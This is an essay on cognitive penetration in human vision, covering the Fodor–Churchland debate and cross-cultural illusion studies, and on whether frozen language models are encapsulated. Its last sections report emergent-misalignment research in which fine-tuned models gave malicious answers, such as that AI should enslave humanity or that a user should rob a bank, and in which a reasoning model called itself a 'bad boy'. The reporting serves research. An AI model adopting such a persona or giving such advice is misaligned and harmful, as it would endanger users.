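In *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality* (1988), the philosopher Paul Churchland granted that nobody can make the Müller-Lyer illusion go away by a passing effort of thought, but pointed out that no one had claimed that a new belief changes perception at once. He wrote that most first-year physics students memorize Newton's laws without seeing moving objects any differently, while the few who practise applying them come to see patterns they had missed before.

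The question is therefore partly about how long the change takes. In synchronic penetration, a new belief or experience changes what someone perceives, either at once or within seconds. Diachronic penetration takes weeks or years of learning. McCauley and Henrich note that neither Fodor nor Churchland said how to classify changes that take an intermediate length of time.

Churchland's most striking example involves lenses that turn the visual world upside down. People who wear them are badly disoriented at first, and knowing how the lenses work doesn't help. They adjust after about a week of ordinary activity, and the world reportedly stops looking upside down. When they take the lenses off, they are briefly disoriented again, so something in their visual processing must have changed. Churchland argued that perception is very plastic if a week or two can alter an assumption as basic as which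 way is up.

He also cited reading and music. People learn to take in language through their eyes, or through their fingers if they read Braille, and trained musicians recognize chords and hear structure that other listeners miss. Someone could even learn to hear sounds as frequencies. If the hum of a passing car fell from 262 to 220 cycles per second, she could place its true pitch at the midpoint, 241. The shift of 21 from that pitch is about 9 per cent, so the car would be moving at about 9 per cent of the speed of sound, or 65 miles per hour.

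Fodor (1988), in *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"*, answered that people can adapt to inverting lenses because they have to adapt to growth. As children's bodies change, their brains must keep adjusting the relation between where things appear and how to reach them, and the lenses require an extreme version of the same adjustment. Fodor cited Held and Bossom (1961), who found little adaptation in subjects who were wheeled around passively and could not act on what they saw. On his account, people learn to reach down for what appears to be up. The brief disorientation after the lenses come off fits both this account and Churchland's, since a recalibrated link between eye and hand would also be wrong for a while. Fodor wrote that Churchland needed an example of plasticity that growth gives no reason to expect, such as a change in the visual field from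 learning physics.

Fodor replied that, for music, Churchland had to show three things: that training changes what people hear and not just what they know about it, that this change comes from learning the theory and not just from listening to a lot of music, and that learning acoustics would change hearing in a different way. The listener who works out the car's speed may hear the same hum as everyone else and only be better at naming it.

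Fodor asked in what ways illiterate people were supposed to have poorer vision. Later research gives a partial answer. PsyPost's *Carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy* quotes the researcher Falk Huettig as saying that learning to read substantially changes how people process mirror images and recognize faces. His team found no evidence that it affects visual illusions. So learning to read does alter some visual abilities, as Churchland thought, but it doesn't seem to change the illusions that were Fodor's main evidence. Pylyshyn could add that face recognition happens after early vision.

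They also disagreed about figures that people can see in two ways, such as a drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. Churchland said that people flip the figure at will by changing their assumptions about it. Fodor replied that they do it by looking at a different part of the figure, and that believing it is a duck doesn't help. He compared Churchland to a man who says he can choose his own heart rate because he can touch his toes a hundred times to raise it and take a nap to lower it.

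Fodor thought there was a respectable case for synchronic encapsulation, but on the diachronic question he wrote that "nobody knows what's going on". He added that scientists could still settle their disputes by observation even if training had some effect on perception, as long as people's actual learning histories left them seeing things in much the same way. It would not matter, for instance, if training gave some people sharper eyesight. Churchland objected that assumptions built into everyone's vision might still be false. Fodor agreed, but said he had promised only that observers would agree, not that their shared assumptions would be true.

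### Seventeen societies

Churchland had also suggested that the Müller-Lyer illusion is learned. On a common explanation, people learn to correct for distance when they judge size, and the fins trigger this correction because they resemble the corners of rooms and buildings. If so, someone who grew up in very different surroundings should not experience the illusion. Churchland offered no data on this, but McCauley and Henrich pointed out that Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits had published some in 1966.

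Ethnographers working with these three researchers had tested people in small-scale societies in Africa, Australia and the Philippines, as well as white South Africans, South African mine workers and residents of Evanston, Illinois. McCauley and Henrich count seventeen groups. Participants saw pairs of lines of varying length and said which was longer. The strength of the illusion is how much longer, in per cent, the line that usually looks shorter must be for people to be equally likely to choose either. Adults in Evanston averaged about 19 per cent, so if the line with spreading fins was 10 centimetres long, the other had to be about 11.9 centimetres to look equal. Adults among the San, hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari, averaged about 1 per cent, so the other line had to be about 10.1 centimetres.

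The project included children aged five to eleven in many of the groups. Their averages ranged from more than 20 per cent in Evanston to 3 per cent among the Bété of Ivory Coast and zero among the Suku of the Congo. Across societies, the children's averages correlated at 0.81 with the adults', and McCauley and Henrich conclude that most of the difference between cultures is in place by age eleven. American studies suggest that susceptibility falls between ages five and twelve, rises somewhat until about twenty and then stays level until old age. McCauley and Henrich therefore argue that whatever causes the cultural differences acts before age twenty. They add that in South Africa many more men than women went to work in cities and mines, yet men and women hardly differed in how strongly they saw the illusion.

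Segall and his colleagues thought the cause was "carpentered" surroundings, full of straight edges and right angles. McCauley and Henrich leave the cause open and mention pictures drawn in perspective as another possibility. Their argument requires only that some childhood experience makes the difference.

Even if taken at face value, these results are compatible with much of Fodor's theory. McCauley and Henrich say that the results show neither synchronic nor diachronic penetration in adults. An adult who has the illusion still cannot get rid of it by thinking. McCauley and Henrich compare vision with language, where Japanese speakers have trouble telling the English "r" from "l" because of the language they heard as children. A module could acquire part of its database in a sensitive period, a stage when experience shapes a system more strongly than it does later, and be encapsulated from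 then on. The results are more damaging to Fodor's hope that people everywhere share the same basic observations.

It is also debatable whether they show cognitive penetration at all. McCauley and Henrich count changes due to experience as penetration, as well as those due to beliefs. But Pylyshyn's definition requires the change to be logically related to what a person believes or wants, and growing up among right angles need not involve any particular belief.

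### The case against a cultural origin

Amir and Firestone argue that these results have been badly misread. They present five kinds of evidence against what they call the cultural byproduct hypothesis, the idea that the illusion comes from visual experience found only in certain cultures, so that most people in history would not have seen it.

Some of the evidence comes from animals. Santacà and Agrillo (2020) taught guppies to swim to the longer of two lines for food, then showed them the Müller-Lyer figure. The fish tended to choose the line that looks longer to people. They had grown up in a tank with gravel, plants and transparent walls, and could never have seen the outside corner of a building. Other researchers have found the illusion in pigeons, parakeets, capuchin monkeys and bearded dragons, though a study of pet dogs did not find it.

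People can also encounter the relevant visual patterns without buildings. Howe and Purves (2005) used a laser scanner to measure distances in outdoor scenes with few if any human artefacts. They looked for places where the image matched the lines and fins of the figure, then checked the size of the objects that produced them. Lines with spreading fins were more likely to come from physically longer objects. Scenes with buildings showed the same tendency, but no more strongly. The ethnographers' notes describe hills, grassland and similar scenery at many of the Segall team's sites, so people there would have seen much the same patterns.

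The illusion also survives when semicircles or groups of dots replace the fins, which is hard to reconcile with explanations that depend on straight lines and sharp angles. It occurs in touch as well. Suzuki and Arashida (1992) had blindfolded people trace raised lines on braille paper, and one line had to be 30 per cent longer than the other for the two to feel equal, compared with 28 per cent for the visual version. People who have been blind from birth feel the illusion at least as strongly as sighted people do.

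Perhaps the most direct evidence is from Gandhi and colleagues (2015), who tested nine children in India, aged 8 to 16, after surgery for cataracts they were born with. The children wore an eyepatch for 48 hours and saw several versions of the figure soon after it came off. Every child chose the line with spreading fins as the longer one in every version.

Joseph Henrich and colleagues had already criticized this study in 2022 for its tiny sample, its crude measure and its lack of information about how much the children had been able to see earlier in life. Amir and Firestone reply that if the children had been guessing, all nine would have chosen the same line only once in 512 times, even on a single trial. Some of the children may have been able to tell light from dark before the operation, but that would hardly have taught them about corners. The reply makes a convincing case that the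 illusion can exist without visual experience, but it doesn't settle how strong the illusion was, because the children only had to say which line was longer. Experience could still strengthen or weaken an illusion that people are born with.

The answer depends largely on Segall's data, in which Amir and Firestone also find much to criticize. They list sixteen samples and note that Segall's team excluded people whose answers seemed confused or biased, in some groups more than half. Segall and his colleagues wrote that including everyone would have brought the Zulu sample closer to the Western ones. Amir and Firestone list 100 Zulu participants, but McCauley and Henrich's table has only 35, and the exclusions probably account for most of the difference.

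Translation is another problem. Some ethnographers were not sure what their interpreters had told participants, and one admitted being tempted to correct people who gave unexpected answers. McCauley and Henrich defended the methods, arguing that the ethnographers worked from a detailed 70-page booklet and that African farming groups with very different languages gave similar results, which would be surprising if translation errors were important. But similar results do not rule out an error common to all the sites that used interpreters. The correlation between children and adults does not settle the matter either, because a misunderstanding at one site could have affected both age groups.

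The link with carpentry looks weaker still. Of the non-Western groups, only the Zulu and the San lived mainly in round or curved shelters. The Bété had rectangular houses, doors and windows but were among the groups least susceptible to the illusion. The mine workers were also among the least susceptible, though they spent their days among rails and tunnels. McCauley and Henrich could reply that the miners had not grown up there. Contrary to Segall's later results, W. H. R. Rivers (1905) found the illusion strongest among the Urali and Sholaga, who lived in thatched huts in the Indian jungle, and weaker among the English.

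Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* reports that researchers now widely dispute the carpentry explanation. The stronger claim, that the illusion exists only because of certain cultures, looks untenable given the evidence from the blind children and the animals. The evidence that the illusion's strength varies with upbringing is poor, but upbringing may still have some effect.

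### Newer comparisons

Research on other illusions has kept open the question of how much culture affects vision. In *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) expressly disagree with Amir and Firestone that culture has little effect. They compared people in British and American cities, a developing Namibian town and rural Namibian villages, and report profound differences, including in how people see lines in the café wall illusion. The related paper *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception* reports that rural participants often failed to see things that were obvious to British and American participants, and vice versa.

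One of the largest differences involves the Coffer illusion, in which people can see either rectangles or circles. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* reports that 97 per cent of American and British participants saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96 per cent of Himba participants from traditional villages in Namibia saw only circles or saw them first. Since the pattern is ambiguous, like the duck-rabbit, the groups may differ in what they attend to. Pylyshyn allows for such differences in attention, and Fodor gave much the same answer to Churchland. The failures to see shapes or lines in other figures would be harder to explain this way. None of these comparisons shows that buildings are the cause, since villages and cities differ in many other ways.

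Differences in attention may also explain some contrasts between other cultures. Michael Frank and colleagues compared people in China and the United States in a study described by Scientific American. They found no strong cultural differences in the Ebbinghaus illusion, where a circle looks smaller if large circles surround it. But when people described a picture they had just seen, the Chinese participants said more about the background and the Americans more about the objects in front.

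If adults could train themselves out of an illusion, that would be closer to what Churchland had in mind and would conflict with the idea that susceptibility is fixed by age twenty. *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions* (2025) compared 44 people who interpret medical images, such as radiologists, with 107 psychology and medical students. The experts were less susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion and to two of the three others tested. The researchers suggest the experts may have learned to focus on details and ignore irrelevant surroundings. But people who are naturally good at this may also be more likely to become radiologists. Testing the same people before and after training would help separate the two explanations.

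## Whether a model with frozen weights is encapsulated

A user can argue with a frozen language model all afternoon, and its weights will be the same at the end as they were at the start. This seems to resemble the way the Müller-Lyer lines keep looking unequal to someone who has measured them. It is tempting to conclude that the model is encapsulated in Fodor's sense:

1. A system is encapsulated if what the rest of the mind knows cannot alter it.
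2. Nothing that anyone tells a frozen model alters its weights, and the weights fix its input-output mapping.
3. Therefore, the mapping of a frozen model is encapsulated.

A simple experiment shows that the conclusion is false. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models 100 factual questions, each with a one-sentence document that stated a wrong answer. When told to answer only from the document, the models gave its answer essentially every time. When told to rely on their own knowledge instead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the document's answer 7.6 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 6.1 per cent. The weights, questions and documents were the same in both conditions, so a line of instructions was enough to change most of the answers.

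### Two meanings of "alter"

The argument uses "alter" in two senses. Altering a model's weights replaces one function with another, while encapsulation concerns what information a function can use as it computes. A fixed function can still use a great deal of information. For example, the rule for addition never changes, but the value of 2 + b depends on b.

To make this more precise, the complete input x can be split into s, the picture or question at issue, and b, everything else in the context. If the weights θ are frozen, p(y | s, b; θ) is the same on every date. The model is encapsulated from b only if

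p(y | s, b; θ) = p(y | s, b′; θ) for every b and b′

Neither condition implies the other. Pylyshyn's definition of cognitive penetrability may add to the confusion, because he defines it in terms of beliefs changing the function that a system computes. He means the function from the stimulus s alone to y. A frozen model computes a different function from s to y for each b, even though its function of s and b together never changes.

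A frozen model is closed to some information because of how the product assembles its context. For example, what one user mentions on Monday cannot affect another user's answer on Tuesday, and a model without web access cannot use this morning's news. Adding a search tool or a memory store removes this barrier without changing the weights.

So there are four possible combinations:

| | Restricted in what it consults | Open in what it consults |
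|---|---|---|
| **Fixed over time** | A pocket calculator | A frozen language model |
| **Changeable over time** | Early vision as Fodor describes it | A language model retrained every day |

A calculator uses only the keys someone presses and perhaps a stored number. The model retrained every day can use anything in its context, and it may respond differently to the same context tomorrow. Early vision is the hardest to place. *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision* (2025) quotes Fodor's 1983 description of modules as "innately specified" and "hardwired", which would group early vision with the calculator. But by 1988 Fodor accepted that perception adjusts as children grow, and he left open what long training might do.

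A test for drift keeps all of x fixed, but a test of what information a model can use has to vary b while keeping the weights fixed.

### Image encoders that never read the question

Part of a frozen model can be encapsulated even if the whole is not. Many models that accept pictures begin with an image encoder, a network that turns the picture into lists of numbers for the language model to use. In the mainstream design, as Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Position*, the encoder processes the image once, before any reasoning in language begins. The user's question cannot reach the encoder, so the encoder produces the same numbers whether the user asks about a cat or a bookshelf in the picture.

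Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences in *Steerable Visual Representations*. They used an image editor to add one of five objects to pictures of six kinds of scene, such as kitchens. Given a kitchen with a fruit bowl, an encoder had to find another kitchen with a fruit bowl. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time, and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, succeeded 44 per cent of the time. CLIP and SigLIP, which learned from images paired with text, also did poorly. Combining their output with a representation of the object's name hardly helped, and using the name of the wrong object made no difference.

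CLIP's image encoder closely resembles a Fodorian module. Captions shaped the encoder during training, but it cannot take a caption as input while it processes a picture. In the terms of the debate about human vision, this is diachronic penetration by language without synchronic penetration.

Further training can also remove the barrier. Ruthardt and colleagues added connections that carry text into the layers of DINOv2, using 21 million new parameters and leaving all the original weights unchanged. Each connection passes through a gate whose value is tanh(α), where α starts at zero, so at first the encoder computes exactly what it did before. As training moves α away from zero, the text begins to have an effect. The success rate rose to 96 per cent, and fell by 48 percentage points when the text named the wrong object. *Query-adaptive Recurrent Tokenization* (2026) lists several other encoders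 that take the question into account, so the usual arrangement is a design choice.

An encapsulated encoder limits the rest of the model, because later stages can only work with what it passes on. Gao and colleagues argue that reasoning step by step in text recovers little of the spatial detail the encoder loses. But later stages can also override what the encoder got right. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, recoloured objects in photographs, such as a banana made purple, and asked six models for the colour of either "the banana" or "the object" inside a box. Naming the object lowered a model's probability of reporting the pictured colour by 0.04 to 0.09. Xie and Alanwar cite work by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues in which the model encoded the image correctly but went wrong when weighing it against what it had learned. If the same happened here,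 answering "yellow" for the purple banana is closer to a mistake of judgement than of early vision.

### When a model keeps its trained answer

Models sometimes stick to what they learned in training even when the context contradicts it, which can look like encapsulation. In a test by Jeripity Venkata with 450 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a document's wrong answer 99.1 per cent of the time when it saw only the document and the question, and 85.1 per cent of the time when it had answered the question earlier in the conversation. In the second case, the rate was 71.7 per cent for the third of questions about the most popular subjects and 95.3 per cent for the third about the most obscure.

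But a system can have access to a source and still give it little weight. Fodor's argument from the Müller-Lyer illusion doesn't rule this out for human vision, and the possibility is hard to test because nobody can instruct the visual system to give a belief more weight. Experimenters can give a language model such an instruction. When the prompt said to use only the document, resistance almost disappeared, even for famous facts. A single context that changes the answer is enough to refute encapsulation, even if other contexts fail to change it, because those may only have been unpersuasive.

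Models can also fail to ignore a source when they should. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge and showed it passages that it was supposed to disregard. Its accuracy was 89.2 per cent when the passage agreed with what it had learned, 71.8 per cent when the passage made an implausible contrary claim and 33.7 per cent when the contrary claim was plausible. Trained knowledge also affected answers when the instructions were to rely only on the passage. Accuracy was then about 31 points lower with an implausible contrary claim than with a passage that agreed with what the model had learned. GPT-5.5 was much better at ignoring documents in Jeripity Venkata's test, perhaps because a single sentence is less persuasive than a whole passage.

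Changes to a prompt that have no logical bearing on the answer can still change a model's response. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 openly available models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Changing only the form of the question, for example to "Of course, the capital of Poland is", shifted how often a model gave the memorized answer by up to 95 percentage points. In one small model, Pythia-2.8B, inserting about 128 tokens on plant-cell biology before the question raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29 to 93 per cent. In some other models, unrelated text had the opposite effect.

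If a model names a capital because a document does, that would count as cognitive penetration under Pylyshyn's definition. If text about plant cells changed the model's answer about the capital of Poland, that would not count, because the change would have no logical relation to what the text says. It would still violate the equation for encapsulation, because changing b would have changed the answer. A frozen model's answers can therefore be affected by more than its users might want, including irrelevant details of wording.

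### Twenty-five illusions and eight instructions

Visual illusions offer a more direct comparison with people, but models have read about them. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tested models on classic illusions and on altered versions with different correct answers. GPT-5 scored 91.7 per cent on the originals and 4.5 per cent on the altered versions. When the researchers removed the patterns that cause the illusions, the same kind of alteration lowered its score much less, from 96.6 to 52.2 per cent. GPT-5 seems to have often recited the well-known answer to the original illusion. The researchers attribute the errors of some other models, such as the Qwen2.5 family, more to weak image processing.

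Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tried to separate recitation from effects of the picture. The study used 300 images, covering 25 illusions in three versions and four drawings each. Watanabe asked about every image under eight levels of instruction. The first four were a false statement about the image, a neutral question, a warning and a request for the physical fact. The last four told the model that the figure was an illusion, what kind it was, what it was called and finally the true answer. Watanabe tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, each with and without "thinking", which lets the model reason before it answers. With three wordings and 16 repetitions of each, there were 115,200 answers for each of these four settings, or 460,800 in all.

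For the Müller-Lyer figure, the question about the physical fact was "Which line is actually longer?" At the last level, the model was told that the lines were the same length and then asked, "Even so, which line looks longer?" The table shows the share of answers that matched the illusion.

| | Asked for the physical fact | Asked about appearance after the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 without thinking | 13% | 71% |
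| Haiku 5.5 with thinking | 3% | 81% |
| Sonnet 5.5 without thinking | 0.4% | 89% |
| Sonnet 5.5 with thinking | 0.6% | 87% |

The high figures for appearance may not be entirely due to the illusions, because "even so" invites the model to choose a line, and a model might just tend to say "top". The reversed images control for that tendency. In 13 of the illusions, reversing the parts that cause the illusion, such as the fins, moves the effect to the other side, so a model that always says "top" matches the illusion half the time. After being told the truth, Sonnet with thinking chose the illusion's side in 85 per cent of the answers that named a side. Haiku without thinking did so in 55 per cent, so its choices hardly depended on parts such as the fins.

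The other 12 illusions call for a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the figure contains a triangle. For these, Watanabe used control images that looked broadly the same but lacked the feature that causes the illusion. In the Kanizsa triangle, three notched discs seem to mark the corners of an undrawn triangle. When the notches faced outwards, people would see no triangle, but the models still reported one at least 90 per cent of the time. They also reported movement in control versions of two patterns that seem to move. In these cases, the models were apparently answering from the shape of a familiar figure. After allowing for both problems, Watanabe found that the picture itself affected the answers in 16 of the 25 illusions for Sonnet with thinking and in six for Haiku without it.

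These answers resemble those of a person who has measured the lines and still sees one as longer. Watanabe concludes, however, that the data cannot show whether the model misjudges the lengths or has only learned a description of how such figures look. Many texts explain that the line with spreading fins looks longer. A model that has learned this rule could apply it to a new drawing, and to its reversal, without misjudging any length. The reversed images rule out a preference for one side, and the control images reveal answers based on the figure's general look, but neither rules out a rule about fins. Telling the model that the lines are equal doesn't contradict the rule either, because the rule is about how the lines look to people.

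The correct answers about physical fact are also ambiguous, because the two sides were always equal in comparison figures with fins or similar features. Real differences of 10 per cent appeared only in some control images, where the models usually detected them. A model could therefore have answered "same" because it recognized the illusion, as GPT-5 seems to have done in the study by Sun, Li and colleagues. It would be more informative to show models drawings that combine fins with a real difference, and to ask about both fact and appearance.

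On either explanation, instructions affect the answers of the model as a whole. When asked what was "actually" the case, the models gave almost no illusion answers to the same pictures. If anything in these models resembles Fodor's visual module, it is a component such as the image encoder. Watanabe's experiment recorded only the final answers, so it could not examine that component separately.

### Specialized parts are not necessarily encapsulated

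In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks that covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of almost identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. To estimate how much each neuron (a small computing unit in the network) mattered for a task, they multiplied the difference in its activity between the two problems by how sensitive the answer was to that activity.

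The most important 0.1 per cent of neurons overlapped by 12.9 per cent on average between tasks in the same area, but by only 3 per cent between tasks in different areas. The researchers then replaced the activity of one task's top neurons with the same neurons' activity on the alternative problem. This lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 per cent on other tasks in the same area and by 2.5 per cent on tasks in other areas. This is good evidence that different parts of these models have different functions.

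The experiment doesn't show what information those parts can use. A hospital pharmacist has a specialized job but may consult the patient's entire record. Similarly, neurons that matter for physical reasoning might draw on social information whenever it is relevant, and the experiment would give the same result if the test problems didn't require social information. Han and colleagues expect the parts to interact. For example, they say that predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel may require logic, an understanding of motives and some physics, such as whether a bullet could have come through a window.

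To test for encapsulation, researchers would have to change information from one area while keeping the rest of the problem the same, then check whether the output of another area's neurons changes when that information is relevant. "Modular" in the title refers to specialization, whereas Fodor considered encapsulation the essential feature of a module.

### Context as a temporary change of weights

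A more technical objection challenges the distinction between consulting information and changing the function. Most language models are transformers. They alternate between attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which processes the result for each token. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that removing the context and changing the MLP's weights in the right way gives exactly the same output as keeping the context.

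Let a be the output of attention for the current token without the context, a_C the output with it, and W the MLP's first set of weights. With the context, the MLP begins by computing W a_C. Without it, the MLP gets the same result if its weights are W + ΔW, where

ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

If W, a and a_C were the single numbers 2, 3 and 4.5, the result with the context would be 2 × 4.5 = 9. The formula gives ΔW = 1, so the result without the context is (2 + 1) × 3, which is also 9. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the proof to more positions in the text and to later layers. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended it to the designs of current models. In that paper's tests on Gemma 3, Google's openly available model, the altered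 model without the context matched the original almost perfectly for both text and images.

A model's stored weights can stay frozen even if every prompt amounts to new weights, because the weight change is "never performed on the hardware", as Dherin and colleagues stress. Their formula also holds for a network with random weights that has learned nothing. Any function of two inputs can be rewritten as a separate function of one input for each value of the other, so the rewriting alone doesn't show that the model has learned anything. Dherin and colleagues also offer evidence that it sometimes reflects learning. On simple regression problems, the implied weight changes pointed in much the same direction as those from actual fine-tuning.

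The implied change also differs from token to token. If another token in the same context has a = 1 and a_C = 2, the weight would have to be 4 instead of 3. Goldwaser and colleagues therefore recomputed the weights for every token the model produced. Retraining gives one set of weights that the model uses for every token and every user.

The result does show that a single answer is not enough to tell whether the information behind it came from the context or the weights. The difference appears in other conversations, where a frozen model responds as if the context had never existed. The result still does not make the argument from frozen weights sound. If implied changes count as altering the weights, what people tell the model alters them, and the second premise is false. If they don't count, the premise is true but does not settle what information the model can use.

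Information can be moved from a context into θ in practice. Dherin and colleagues also computed a single fixed weight change, which they call a thought patch, that approximates the effect of a context on many different tokens. They tested it on a one-layer model trained on regression problems, and the approximation improved as they fitted it to more examples, up to 100. If an engineer saved such a patch in a language model, information from one context would become part of θ. The patched model would then apply it to everyone's questions, including those unrelated to the original context.

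## How fine-tuning on one task changes answers to unrelated inputs

A model uses the same weights for every input, so fine-tuning it on one task may also change its answers to questions the training data didn't cover. These answers may change a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how much the new task and the other questions rely on the same weights.

### How one training step affects other inputs

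Let f(x) be a model's output for the input x, and let L be the penalty for that output. The gradient ∇f(x) is a list with one entry for each weight, which gives the rate at which the output would rise if that weight rose slightly. One step of gradient descent on x changes the weights by

Δθ = −η ∇f(x) ∂L/∂f(x)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and ∂L/∂f(x) is the rate at which the penalty rises with the output. The output for another input, x′, depends on the same weights. If the step is small, it changes by about ∇f(x′)·Δθ, so

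Δf(x′) ≈ −η ∇f(x′)·∇f(x) ∂L/∂f(x)

The dot product ∇f(x′)·∇f(x) measures how much the two gradients overlap by multiplying them weight by weight and adding up the results. A small training step on x moves the outputs for x and x′ in the same direction if the dot product is positive, and in opposite directions if it is negative. If it is zero, the step has almost no effect on the output for x′.

For example, a simple spam filter might score an email by adding 0.6 for each "invoice" and 0.8 for each "prize", with higher scores meaning the email is more likely to be spam. An email that contains "invoice" once scores 0.6, but a user marks it as legitimate, so its score should have been 0. If the penalty is half the squared error, ∂L/∂f(x) is the error itself, 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight for "invoice" falls by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

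| Email | Times "invoice" appears | Times "prize" appears | Overlap with the training email | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training email | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| An email that shares a word with it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| An email that shares no word with it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In this filter, the gradient is the list of word counts, so people can tell which emails will affect each other by comparing their words. In a neural network, the gradient depends on the network's internal activity. Two texts with no words in common can have overlapping gradients, and people can't tell this by reading them. The gradients also change as the weights do, so the formula is accurate only for small steps.

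### From handwritten digits to language models

Ren and Sutherland (2025) apply this kind of analysis to language models in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, and Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), sets it out in more detail. The thesis splits the effect of one training example on another into three factors: the overlap of their gradients, the gap between the model's current prediction and the training target, and an adjustment for the constraint that probabilities must add up to one. The gap shrinks as the model learns the example.

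Ren first tested this on a network that reads handwritten digits. One step of training on a "4" also made the network more likely to label a 9 as "4", but hardly affected how it labeled a 0. The ranking of how strongly digits affected each other stayed fairly stable for most of the training, so the effects of many steps could add up.

The same approach works for a language model if the output is the log probability of an answer. Ren fine-tuned several small models on 5,000 prompts with good responses and tracked the probability of responses other than the training target. Rephrased versions of the target became more likely at first and less likely later. Ren explains this by two opposing effects. Training on the target raises the probability of similar responses, but it also pushes down the probability of every other response, because the probabilities must sum to one. As the model learns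 the target, the first effect weakens until the second is larger. Versions of the target with the words scrambled were so unlike it that their probability fell from the start.

When the training data included questions A and B, the model became steadily more likely to give B's answer to A. For example, a model trained on questions about two drugs might become more likely to give the dose of one when asked about the other. Ren and Sutherland hypothesize that this explains some of the false statements models make after fine-tuning.

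Training a model to avoid one answer can also change the probabilities of its other answers. Suppose four answers have probabilities of 70, 20, 9 and 1 per cent, and a developer trains the model against the last one. In the simplified model that Ren analyses, one large step could change the probabilities to about 80, 14, 6 and 0.2 per cent. Most of the most likely answer's gain comes from the two middle answers, which the training did not target. Ren calls this the squeezing effect. It is one reason why some methods that train on pairs of preferred and rejected responses can make even the preferred responses less likely if they run for too long.

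### Insecure code and malicious answers

What the inputs have in common is harder to see, even in hindsight, in an experiment that Betley and colleagues published in 2025 and later in *Nature*. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained security flaws the user had not asked for. The models then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites the answer that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. Giordani (2025) reports in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that it was most pronounced in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available model for programming.

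Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. Training on secure code did not have this effect, so further training on code was not enough to cause it. Training on code with the same flaws also had little or no effect when the user had asked for the flaws for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner. The models in the main experiment must therefore have learned something that depended on the request as well as the code. They may have learned to act like someone who harms people who ask for help.

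According to the formula, the two kinds of request should produce different gradients even when the code is identical. Giordani tested this in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and found that gradients were often similar for examples with the same kind of request, and unrelated or opposed for examples with different kinds. But Giordani subtracted the average gradient before comparing examples. If that average covered both kinds of request, two groups of equal size would come out as opposites whatever they contained, just as subtracting the average of 5 and 7 turns them into −1 and +1. The result is therefore good evidence that the two kinds of request teach the model different things, but weaker evidence that they teach it opposite things.

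A more direct test compares the gradients of the insecure code with those of the malicious answers. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, did this for two models that had already learned from the insecure code. They collected each model's malicious answers to non-programming questions and measured how far the gradient of each training example overlapped with the gradients of these answers. They then compared the 6,000 insecure examples with 6,000 closely matched secure ones. A randomly chosen insecure example had greater overlap than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5 per cent of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4 per cent of the time in a Qwen model, where chance would be 50 per cent. This supports the explanation by gradient overlap, though only modestly for Qwen. However, they took these measurements after training, whereas the formula depends on the overlap at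 each training step.

### A "toxic persona" inside GPT-4o

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) showed that the training data need not be code to cause broad misalignment. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with correct and incorrect answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on the incorrect answers in any of these areas, but not after fine-tuning on the correct ones. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example in which a user needs money quickly and asks for ten ideas. The original GPT-4o began with freelance work. After training on bad advice about cars, it began with robbing a bank, followed by a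 Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the models had simply copied the character of the model that wrote the bad answers. They used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for its own wrong answers. A reward carries far less information than a full answer to copy, but o3-mini also became misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy".

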